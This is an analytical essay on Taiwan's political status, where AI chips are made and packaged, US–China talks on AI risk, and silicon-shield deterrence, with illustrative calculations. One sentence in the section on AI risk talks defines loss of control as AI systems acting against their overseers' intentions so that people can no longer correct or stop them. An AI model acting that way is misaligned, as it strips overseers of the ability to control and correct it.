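# Taiwanese chipmaking, US–China talks on AI, and the Taiwan question

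## Background on Taiwan's status, AI chips and US–China talks

Taiwan is a self-governing island democracy of 23.2 million people off the coast of China. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims the island as its territory, though it has never ruled it. The United States has no diplomatic relations with Taiwan but sells it weapons. Companies in Taiwan make or finish most of the chips that train and run advanced AI models. The most important is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, a firm that manufactures chips designed by other firms.

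In September 2026 Washington and Beijing launched an official dialogue on AI but left their differences over Taiwan unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). AI depends on Taiwan for much of its hardware. One view is that this dependence makes it impossible to separate talks on AI risk from Taiwan policy. Another is that it gives both governments more reason to talk.

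### Taiwan's status

The dispute dates from the Chinese civil war. The government of the Republic of China (ROC) took over Taiwan from Japan in 1945. In 1949 it lost the mainland to the Communists, who established the PRC, and retreated to the island. The United States continued to recognize the ROC as the government of China until January 1, 1979, when it switched recognition to Beijing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan has since become a democracy, with direct presidential elections starting in 1996. Its current president, Lai Ching-te, calls it a sovereign country.

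Under its "one-China principle", Beijing maintains that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the PRC is its only legal government. In a 2022 white paper, the Chinese government promised its utmost efforts toward peaceful reunification but would not renounce force (China Daily, *Highlights of white paper on national reunification*).

The American "one-China policy" differs from Beijing's "one-China principle" on Taiwan's sovereignty. Washington recognizes the PRC as the sole legal government of China, but it only "acknowledges" Beijing's view that Taiwan belongs to China and takes no position of its own on who has sovereignty over the island. The Chinese text of the 1972 communiqué translated "acknowledges" as *renshi*, "to be aware of", while the Chinese text from 1978 used *chengren*, "to recognize", which implies agreement. *Beijing's "One China Principle"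 and the U.S. "One China Policy"* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, calls this a deliberate mistranslation. Washington's standard phrase is that it "does not support" Taiwan independence, and in 2026 Chinese officials were still pressing it to say that it "opposes" independence. In November, Chinese state media reported that President Trump had used the older wording, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). Changing the verb would cost Washington no money but would matter a great deal in Taipei, which makes it a natural request for Beijing in negotiations over other issues.

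Three joint communiqués with Beijing, the Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances to Taipei guide US policy on Taiwan, but they are not entirely consistent. The two governments dealt with recognition in the communiqués of 1972 and 1978 and left arms sales to the third, in August 1982. In that communiqué, Washington stated that it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan, that its sales would not exceed the level of the years since 1979, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) reproduces the key passages of all three communiqués.

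Under the *Taiwan Relations Act*, which Congress passed in 1979, the United States "will make available" the weapons that Taiwan needs for its self-defense. The president and Congress are to decide what to provide "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". On a plain reading, "solely" rules out reducing a weapons package in return for a Chinese concession on another issue, such as AI or trade.

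President Ronald Reagan tried to reassure Taipei while his diplomats were still negotiating the third communiqué. In July 1982 he had the American representative in Taipei deliver a set of statements to Taiwan's president, which people now call the Six Assurances. The American Institute in Taiwan, the nonprofit corporation that does the work of a US embassy there, has published the declassified cable. According to it, the United States had not agreed:

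- to set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan;
- to consult Beijing before making such sales;
- to mediate between Taipei and Beijing;
- to revise the Taiwan Relations Act;
- to take any position on sovereignty over Taiwan.

The sixth assurance was that Washington would never press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing. The cable also made any reduction in arms sales conditional on Beijing keeping to a peaceful policy, and a more hostile stance would void the understanding. At least for the American side, this condition reconciles the promise to sell fewer arms with the promise to keep selling them.

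It is unclear how far the assurances bind a president today. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) finds that three official versions differ in verb tense. In the original cable, five of the six are in the past tense. On a narrow reading, Reagan was reporting what his negotiators had refused in 1982, and a later president could consult Beijing about arms sales without breaking a promise. On a broader reading, the assurances are standing policy. Congress has cited them in 11 laws since 2017 without settling the matter. A bill now before Congress would let it review a president's proposal to pause arms sales to Taiwan or to negotiate with Beijing about them.

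The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2026 Trump said he was holding back a $14 billion weapons package for Taiwan and called it "a very good negotiating chip". It also reports that a few weeks later his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Congress that "we don't consult with the Chinese" on arms sales. If the United States is willing to bargain over weapons for Taiwan in one negotiation, Beijing has some reason to seek concessions on them in others, including a negotiation about AI.

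None of these documents obliges the United States to fight for Taiwan, and it ended its defense treaty with the ROC in 1980. The Taiwan Relations Act makes it US policy to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, and to regard even a boycott or embargo as of "grave concern". But the Act leaves the president and Congress to decide how to respond if a danger arises. This is usually called strategic ambiguity. Its defenders argue that it deters both a Chinese attack and a Taiwanese declaration of independence, because neither government can be sure whether the United States would intervene. Some people think the world's need for Taiwanese chips provides the protection that the law does not guarantee, an argument known as the silicon shield.

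### How an AI chip gets made

The Blackwell is an AI chip from Nvidia, a company based in Santa Clara, California. It is a GPU, a type of processor first used to draw video-game graphics and later found to suit the parallel arithmetic of AI. Nvidia designs the chip in the United States but owns no chip factories. In its annual report, Nvidia lists the companies that do the physical work and describes its supply chain as mainly concentrated in Asia (NVIDIA, 2026).

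Manufacturing starts with the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC prints many copies of the circuit onto a silicon wafer and cuts them apart. It does this in Taiwan and, for some Blackwell chips, at a newer plant in Phoenix, Arizona. The South Korean company Samsung also makes chips for Nvidia.

A logic die is of little use for AI without memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that hold data and feed it to the processor very quickly. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. The B300, a recent Blackwell model, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, slightly more than twice as much as Nvidia's older H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

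The logic die and the memory stacks must then be joined, a step the industry calls advanced packaging. TSMC's main method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, so that data travels only a short distance between them. Conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*, every Blackwell die from the Arizona plant still goes to Taiwan for packaging. A wafer factory in the United States is therefore not enough to produce a finished AI chip there. Nvidia says it is starting to package chips in Arizona too, with the American company Amkor and the Taiwanese company SPIL.

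In the last step, the Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Pegatron and Inventec build finished chips into servers and racks, the cabinets that fill a data center. Much of this work happens in Taiwan, but some is done elsewhere, and Foxconn and Wistron are setting up assembly in Texas. In an article about its suppliers in Taiwan, NVIDIA counts 25 factory sites there that contribute components for the racks of its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin.

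Google, Amazon and AMD, the other leading American designers of AI chips, use much the same supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. If Taiwan's factories stopped but its ports stayed open, customers would therefore keep receiving chips for roughly two months, whereas a port closure would stop deliveries immediately.

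### AI risk talks and trade talks about chips

AI risk talks are official discussions between the US and Chinese governments about dangers from AI, which fall into four categories. An accident is an unintended failure, such as an AI system mismanaging a power grid. Misuse is a person or group using a working system to cause harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. In military use, commanders may trust an AI system's judgment too much, or one side may misread what the other side's autonomous weapons are doing. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop them.

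On all four, a failure in one country can hurt the other, so officials in each have some reason to want the other's laboratories to be careful. A modest result of such talks would be a hotline, a promise to report incidents or an agreed rule about nuclear weapons. A more ambitious one would be a limit on the AI systems themselves, with some way to check that each side complies.

Trade talks about chips concern who may buy what, and on which terms. Officials can bargain over such terms in a way that they cannot bargain over whether an AI system is under control. Nvidia's annual report gives examples. In August 2022 the US government began to require licenses for exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. In April 2025 it extended the requirement to the H20, a weaker chip, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. That August the government licensed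 some H20 sales, and officials said they expected it to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue. In February 2026 it licensed small sales of the stronger H200, on condition that the chips first pass through the United States for inspection, where they incur a 25 percent tariff. Chinese officials, meanwhile, have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products.

How hard it is to keep AI talks separate from other US–China issues may depend a lot on how ambitious the talks are. Export controls on AI chips limit how much computing power Chinese developers can get, so a Chinese negotiator who hears an American proposal for limits on AI may reasonably ask whether the controls are negotiable too. An agreement to cap AI development would probably also require someone to count chips, which would bring the talks back to Taiwan's chip factories. A less ambitious agreement, such as a hotline for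 accidents, would raise neither problem.

### Two claims and what each predicts

The first view, the inseparability claim, is that because AI depends on Taiwan, the two governments cannot separate talks on AI risk from their dispute over the island. If that is right, disputes over Taiwan should stop the talks or lead one side to demand concessions for continuing them. After a large American arms sale to Taiwan, for example, Beijing would cancel the next meeting on AI, or keep it in exchange for a delay to the next weapons package or a US statement that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence. Washington could likewise suspend AI talks over Chinese military exercises around the island.

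Chinese leaders already warn that disputes over Taiwan could damage relations with the United States. In May 2026 President Xi Jinping told Trump that mishandling Taiwan would put "the entire relationship in great jeopardy", AP reported. In November he urged the United States to do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). But both warnings were about relations in general. Beijing was already disputing US arms sales to Taiwan in 1982, long before AI chips existed, so if it breaks off AI talks after an arms sale, its decision may have nothing to do with chips.

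China and the United States also cooperate on narcotics and on the return of illegal immigrants, both of which appear in the Chinese account of the leaders' November meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither has much to do with semiconductors. If a quarrel over Taiwan halts this cooperation along with the AI talks, the cause is probably Beijing's general practice of linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. Dependence on Taiwanese chips becomes a better explanation if the AI talks suffer more than the other cooperation, or if officials mention chips when explaining the disruption.

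The shared-interest claim is that dependence gives both governments a reason to talk, since a war over Taiwan could wreck the supply of AI chips. It predicts that they will protect AI talks in a crisis, for instance by keeping a scheduled meeting while they cancel others. It also predicts that they will treat the chip supply as a common interest, in their statements and preferably in their actions. Both parts are necessary because talks that survive a crisis show that the governments can keep them separate from the dispute, but the motive could just as well be fear of AI accidents, which would exist even if no chips came from Taiwan.

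The word "shared" is questionable because it requires China, as well as the United States, to have a reason to want Taiwan's factories running. By early 2026 Nvidia described itself as effectively shut out of China's data-center market. A country that cannot buy the best AI chips loses less when the factories stop, and might even gain if its rival loses more. Beijing may have other reasons to want them running, including its own industry's need for many ordinary Taiwanese chips.

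Both claims can be partly true, because dependence on Taiwan could make the two governments keener to talk and also make the talks easier to disrupt. They might keep a hotline open through a crisis but let negotiations over limits on computing power collapse. The useful evidence for telling the claims apart comes from times when the two governments were at odds over Taiwan and had to decide whether to go ahead with a planned AI meeting. Quieter periods help little, since both claims allow for talks then.

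## What production data show about AI's dependence on Taiwan

People who argue that AI depends on Taiwan often say the island makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, which is roughly right for some chips in some years. The figure is a share of wafers, and in 2025 the makers of AI chips were short of packaging and memory, not wafers. It also doesn't show who buys the chips, which matters a lot for US–China talks because American rules keep Chinese AI companies from using most of what TSMC's best factories can do.

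### Where the "90 percent" comes from

An early version of the figure comes from a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers. Using data for 2019, they put 92 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometers in Taiwan and the other 8 percent in South Korea. (Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation after a length in nanometers. The names no longer match the size of any part of the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer process.)

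"Below 10 nanometers" no longer defines the most advanced chips well. TSMC earned 77 percent of its wafer revenue from 7-nanometer and newer processes in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Since 2019, Intel has also started making sub-10-nanometer chips in Ireland and the United States.

More recent versions of the claim tend to be about TSMC rather than Taiwan. Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025) credits TSMC with over 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, but doesn't define "most advanced" or give a year for the figure. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of "advanced-node" production at about 90 percent, in an analysis that covers the 3- to 5-nanometer processes current AI chips use. But the analysis doesn't independently confirm that share, because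 it uses the share as an input. Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue by estimated wafer prices to get the number of wafers TSMC made, then used the 90 percent share to scale up to a world total.

Taiwan's share must be lower than TSMC's, because TSMC also makes 4-nanometer chips in Arizona. When TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020, it planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers, or about 280,000 a month, over the twelve months that supplied 2025 chip shipments. If the Arizona plant runs at its planned rate, it makes about 7 percent of that total. As a rough estimate, that leaves Taiwan with a little over 80 percent.

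AI uses only a small part of this output. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12 percent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometer wafers in 2025, or 32,000 to 35,000 wafers a month. A plant making 20,000 a month could have supplied more than half of those wafers if it had made only AI chips. But Nvidia shares the Arizona site with Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm, according to the Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026). In an emergency, a government could prioritize AI chips over phone chips, and the site's wafers would then meet much of the demand for AI chips at 2025 volumes.

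### Packaging leaves less slack

Epoch AI estimates that the same four companies used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, and more than 90 percent of its high-bandwidth memory by value. Phone makers can give up wafers to AI companies, but hardly any packaging capacity was left outside AI to reallocate.

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relied on estimates from the trade outlets SemiWiki and TrendForce. They put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, almost a fivefold increase in two years. TSMC added this capacity in Taiwan, so an American plant has to catch up with a total that keeps growing. The increase also suggests that a company with the know-how can add packaging capacity faster than it can build wafer fabs (chip factories),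 which could help reshoring.

Blackwell dies made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, Tom's Hardware reported. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. When it broke ground on another Arizona fab in December, it did not say which chips the packaging lines would handle or when, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Even before the latest expansion, construction of the whole site was scheduled to run past 2030, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Amkor, one of Nvidia's two packaging partners in Arizona, may be quicker, since it said in October 2025 that it expected its new plant near Phoenix to start production in early 2028. On those dates, the United States probably won't package AI chips in large numbers before 2028,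 and until then its main dependence is on Taiwan's packaging plants.

### Reshoring as of late 2026

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, with the most recent $100 billion added in July 2026. President Trump put the total at $365 billion on December 4, at the groundbreaking for the fifth Arizona fab. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) also reported a new $100 billion commitment. According to GeekRadar, TSMC then told Reuters that the total was still $265 billion.

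The money is pledged over many years, so the state of the individual plants is a better guide. The dates below come from GeekRadar; Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*; and 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October earnings call.

| Plant in Phoenix | Process | Status in late 2026 | Volume production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First fab | N4 (4 nm class) | Running | Since late 2024 |
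| Second fab | N3 (3 nm class) | Installing equipment | Target: third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 (2 nm class and newer) | Equipment due from September 2027 | Target: end of the decade |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No date in the December announcement |

TSMC has also started work on a fourth fab. The fifth has no public production date, but the first fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. At that pace, the fifth would reach volume production around 2030.

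Arizona will stay behind Taiwan in process technology. TSMC expects to begin volume production of a newer process, A14, in 2028 and of two refinements of it in 2029, all before the third Arizona fab is running. The lag is only a limited handicap for AI, because AI chips do not use the very newest process. The N4 fab can already make Blackwell dies, and the N3 fab will use a process that AMD and Google already use for AI chips.

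It is less clear how much packaging the new money will buy. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives a total of 12 "semiconductor and packaging facilities". The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) breaks this down into ten wafer fabs and two packaging plants, which would mean that the July expansion added no packaging. But on the July earnings call, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the new investment would "probably" add four or more plants and confirmed that this number included both fabs and advanced packaging plants. Two extra packaging plants could affect Taiwan's importance to AI more than two extra fabs would.

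US officials attribute the July expansion to the trade deal they reached with Taiwan in January 2026. The deal cuts US tariffs on Taiwanese exports to 15 percent, according to Electronics360's *Semiconductor Value Chain*. The Commerce Department values Taiwan's side at $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies in semiconductors and other industries, plus another $250 billion to bring other parts of the chip supply chain to the United States. Wei instead attributed the expansion to strong demand from American customers, and he told an analyst that the schedule would depend on the market. If he is right, a slump in AI spending could delay the plants whatever the trade deal requires.

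Time seems to be a bigger obstacle than cost to making chips outside Taiwan. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin, which was almost 68 percent in the second quarter of 2026, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later. But Wei told analysts that developing a new process, building the capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts".

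Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, doubts that reshoring will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition with China reaches a decisive stage, citing the speed of AI development and shortages of labor and water. This is hard to test because nobody knows when, or whether, a "decisive stage" will come. Plant schedules do support the narrower claim that American fabs and packaging plants will not together be able to supply a large part of the AI industry before about 2028, and perhaps not before 2030.

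TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad. 张 reports that the company plans 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, against five or six abroad. In October it added another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028. Plants vary in size, but if about 70 percent of the new ones are in Taiwan, the island's share of TSMC's output will fall slowly even as American production rises a lot.

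### Samsung and Intel as substitutes

If TSMC makes 90 percent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometer wafers, its competitors make the other 10 percent, or 320,000 to 350,000 wafers a year based on Epoch AI's total. The four big AI chip designers used about 380,000 to 420,000 in 2025. By wafer count alone, Samsung and Intel could almost have met that demand by dropping all their other products.

That is far too generous as a forecast. Engineers design a chip for one foundry's process, so they cannot just send the files to another foundry. They have to redo much of the physical design, test it, and then raise the share of working chips to a tolerable level, which can easily take more than a year. AI companies would want many more chips by then.

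Samsung has the advantage of making logic chips and high-bandwidth memory and doing its own packaging. In 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips that Samsung will make in Texas. Intel has leading-edge fabs in Arizona and has run an advanced-packaging plant in New Mexico since 2024, so it may be the closest substitute for CoWoS in the United States. Package size is a difficulty, though, because Nvidia and its competitors want ever larger ones. Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that he did not think any other company could do this yet. He has an interest in saying so, but his customers' orders suggest that they mostly agree.

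Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory and an apparent competitor to TSMC, could also end up under TSMC's control. Wei confirmed in October that the two companies were discussing how TSMC might use Terafab's capacity, and he insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant. A TSMC plant in Texas would still reduce AI's exposure to a war over Taiwan, because a factory's location matters more than who owns it. It would help less if it depended on engineers in Taiwan to solve its problems.

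### China's side of the dependence

Chinese companies once used TSMC much as American ones do. The US government ended most of this for AI chips. It could do so because TSMC's factories run on American equipment and software, and Washington claims the right to require licenses for what foreign companies make with such tools. In 2020 the Commerce Department used this power against Huawei, the telecoms company that also designs China's leading AI chips, and TSMC stopped supplying it. In October 2022 the department extended the restrictions to AI chips above a certain performance level for any Chinese customer.

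Huawei still obtained chips made by TSMC. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian chip analysis company, took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made die. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die from TSMC. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Officials later told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses two of them, so they were enough for about a million processors. Some of China's apparent self-reliance in AI chips therefore came from a stockpile of dies made in Taiwan.

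The Commerce Department responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nanometers or below to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it told foundries to presume that any logic chip at 16 nanometers or below was a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company could vouch for it. This made it harder to order chips through a front company, because the foundry could no longer take a customer's word for what a chip was.

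That left Huawei with SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC can make 7-nanometer-class chips, but it lacks the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses, because the Dutch government does not let their manufacturer, ASML, sell them to China. With older machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, which raises costs and ruins more chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending the controls, so he had some reason to prefer a low number. Huawei's output has probably grown a good deal since.

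Beijing now seems to want the separation as well. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. The proposal suggests that some Chinese companies still use foreign foundries for chips below the American limits, or hope to. If Beijing adopted it, these companies would be barred from using foreign foundries for advanced chips even if Washington lifted its own restrictions in a trade deal.

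The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that competition over AI has raised Taiwan's importance for Washington much more than for Beijing. It argues that if Xi Jinping's main aim were to seize the chip factories, it would be odd for his government to wean Chinese companies off them. This seems right about Xi's main aim, but a government preparing for a war, or only for the risk of one, would also want its companies to stop relying on factories that the war might destroy. Weaning companies off the factories is therefore weak evidence about China's intentions, but better evidence that its AI industry would have less to lose if the supply of Taiwanese chips were cut off.

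Direct dependence on Taiwan for AI chips has become mostly American. Chinese customers' share of TSMC's revenue also fell, from about a fifth in 2019 to about a tenth in 2024, while the North American share rose from about 60 to about 70 percent. China's remaining dependence is on the less advanced chips that Taiwanese companies make for its cars, appliances and electronics. That dependence gives Beijing a general economic reason to avoid a war, but it is not obvious why it would make Chinese officials keener on talks about AI in particular.

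The Council on Foreign Relations also expects US policymakers to find it increasingly hard to separate the AI competition from the Taiwan issue. This is close to the claim that AI risk talks are inseparable from that issue, but it concerns only the competition.

### What a cut-off would do to installed compute

Losing Taiwan's chip factories would reduce the supply of new AI chips. Existing AI systems would keep running, because data centers would keep the chips they already have.

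Suppose the computing power of the AI chips sold each year grows 2.5-fold annually and has done so for some time. The installed total then grows 2.5-fold a year too. If the world has 100 units of compute today, it will add 150 over the next year and end up with 250. If 90 percent of that new supply stops, the world adds only 15 units and ends up with 115, so installed compute grows 1.15-fold. In general, if a fraction *c* of the new supply stops, the first year's growth factor is 1 + 1.5 × (1 − *c*).

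The table extends this to a second year, on the assumption that the surviving factories cannot expand.

| Installed compute | Today | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cut-off | 100 | 250 | 625 |
| Half of new supply stops | 100 | 175 | 250 |
| 90 percent of new supply stops | 100 | 115 | 130 |

The calculation leaves out retirements, which makes little difference at first because, with growth this fast, only about 3 percent of installed compute is more than four years old. It also leaves out chips already being packaged or shipped when the cut-off begins.

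Without a cut-off, the world would pass 115 units after about eight weeks, so losing 90 percent of the new supply for a year delays growth in compute by about ten months. As a rule of thumb, a severe cut-off delays compute by nearly as long as it lasts. The 50 percent case shows roughly what reshoring could achieve. With half the supply safe, the world would take two years to reach the level it would otherwise have reached in one.

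The length of a cut-off is much harder to estimate. In 2022, people who knew the chip industry guessed that replacing Taiwan's production would take anywhere from a few years to more than a decade. The longer guesses assumed that the world would lose Taiwan's engineers as well as its factories. All of the guesses came before TSMC had made any commercial chips in Arizona, and AI needs few wafers, so they are probably too pessimistic for AI chips now. They were also about chip production rather than AI progress. During a cut-off, researchers would keep finding more efficient methods, and companies could move chips from serving customers to training new models, but researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. It seems reasonable to guess that AI progress would be delayed somewhat less than compute.

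A cut-off could affect the balance between the United States and China more than it affects AI as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has ten times as much AI compute as China and that both totals grow 2.5-fold a year. If a cut-off reduces American growth as in the 90 percent case while China's own factories carry on as before, the American lead falls from tenfold to 4.6-fold after one year and to about twofold after two. China would be unlikely to do that well in practice, because SMIC needs imported equipment, spare parts and materials, and a war over Taiwan would probably bring sanctions on all of them.

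## What deterrence theory says about the silicon shield

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it gained. In the silicon shield argument, Taiwan's chip factories might deter Beijing for two reasons. A war would cut China off from chips it needs, and other countries' need for those chips would bring the United States into the war. The first reason depends on Chinese demand and the second on American demand, though people often treat them as one. American AI companies now rely on Taiwan's best factories far more than Chinese AI companies do, so the first reason has probably weakened, while the second may have strengthened.

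### Two channels in the original argument

Craig Addison, a Hong Kong journalist who had edited an electronics trade magazine, seems to have made the first version of the argument in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000). Taiwan was then the world's third-largest producer of information technology hardware. Addison pointed out that a Chinese attack on companies such as Acer, Quanta and TSMC would also hit the American firms that relied on them, including IBM, Dell and Cisco. He thought the Gulf War of 1991 had more to do with Kuwait's oil than with the US-led coalition's official aim of freeing Kuwait from Iraq, and he expected the United States to protect its supply of computer hardware in the same way.

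In 2000 Addison called American military action "highly probable". In May 2001, a month after President George W. Bush said US forces would protect Taiwan, Addison called it "certain" in an article for the Taipei Times (2001) ahead of his book *Silicon Shield*. He also now said the shield would prevent a blockade as well as a missile attack.

He was much vaguer about what China would lose. He wrote that China was constrained because an attack would have serious consequences for the world economy, and he hoped that President Jiang Zemin, a trained engineer, would understand this better than his generals. Hsieh (2019), who summarizes the book for a Taiwanese magazine, says more plainly that an attack would hurt China's own economy and that foreign dependence on Taiwan would compel other countries to intervene.

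### The decision as an inequality

Suppose Beijing compares attacking Taiwan now with waiting. It attacks only if

*p* × *V* − *C* > *W*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *V* is what Taiwan is worth to Beijing, *C* is Beijing's expected losses from the war, and *W* is the value of waiting, which includes any hope of getting the island later without a war. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the inequality helps show which one a given argument is about.

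The first channel raises *C*, because China loses chips. The second lowers *p* and raises *C*, because if the United States fights, the attack is less likely to succeed and China must also fight another great power. Both of these effects depend on how likely Beijing thinks American intervention is. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, makes the general point that a deterrent depends on both the severity of the threat and its credibility.

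Here is an example with invented numbers. Taiwan is worth 100 to Beijing, and waiting is worth 10. An attack has a 90 percent chance of success if the United States stays out and a 50 percent chance if it fights. China loses 30 from the war in any case, another 20 from lost chips, and another 30 if the United States fights. If Beijing puts the chance of American intervention at 50 percent, the overall chance of success is 70 percent, so the expected gain is 70 and the expected loss is 30 + 20 + 15 = 65. Attacking is then worth 70 − 65 = 5, which is less than 10, so Beijing waits.

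The table shows what happens when China becomes less dependent on Taiwanese chips and the United States becomes more dependent on them.

| Illustrative case | China's chip loss | Chance the US fights | Chance of success | Value of attacking | Beijing's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 20 | 50% | 70% | 5 | Waits |
| China less dependent | 5 | 50% | 70% | 20 | Attacks |
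| Same, US a little likelier to fight | 5 | 60% | 66% | 13 | Attacks |
| Same, US much likelier to fight | 5 | 70% | 62% | 6 | Waits |

In this example, China's lower dependence leads to war unless Beijing believes the United States is at least 64 percent likely to fight. Different numbers would give a different threshold. Whether deterrence gets stronger or weaker overall depends on how much American dependence changes Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States will fight.

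American dependence on Taiwanese chips might not change Beijing's expectations about US intervention much. A country that needs a factory has a reason to defend it, but also to avoid a war that could wreck it, and perhaps to do business with whoever ends up in control. *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (McCallion 2022) rejects the view that the United States should fight to keep its supply of advanced chips. If enough people in Washington agree, Beijing may not expect that dependence to draw the United States into a war.

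The first channel assumes that war stops trade, but Grinberg (2026) argues in *The paradox of wartime commerce* that countries at war often keep trading. Fighting on the island would probably stop its factories whatever the trade rules were. But Beijing would expect a smaller total loss if it thought it could keep buying chips and machines from other countries during a war.

The two channels also support different claims about AI talks. The shared-interest claim depends on the first channel, because it assumes that China wants the factories running. The second channel fits the inseparability claim, because it gives Washington a reason to treat Taiwan's defense as part of its AI policy. For AI chips, dependence on Taiwan has shifted from China toward the United States, which favors the inseparability claim.

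### Political aims and costs already accepted

Beijing wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing would want Taiwan just as much if the island were poor and agrarian, and that a Chinese government that chose war would already have accepted the economic costs.

In the inequality, this objection means that *V* is large. If Taiwan is worth 150 to Beijing instead of 100, attacking in the starting case is worth 40 instead of 5, and losing chips worth 20 is far from enough to prevent it. The objection weakens the second channel less, because American intervention makes Beijing less likely to gain Taiwan at all. Each extra 10 percentage points on the chance of intervention lowers the value of attacking by 7 when Taiwan is worth 100 and by 9 when it is worth 150. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that China's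 need for chips protects Taiwan, but weaker against the claim that America's need does.

The objection about accepted losses holds for a government that has already decided to attack, but it does not show how often expected losses prevent that decision. A loss can deter a leader only if he expects it, so it would be odd if expecting it made it irrelevant. The objection does work against threats to impose a loss that China would suffer anyway, because such threats do not change how war compares with waiting.

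*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris 2021), a proposal for deterring an invasion, argues that China has found the status quo tolerable and has other aims that a war could ruin, including its modernization goals for 2035 and 2049. It quotes a 1975 conversation in which Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that Taiwan could wait a hundred years, and that he would not want it back just then because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. Mao had no prospect of taking the island at the time, so he may have claimed to be patient because he had no alternative. Still, the conversation is some evidence that a Chinese leader can claim Taiwan and see reasons to wait.

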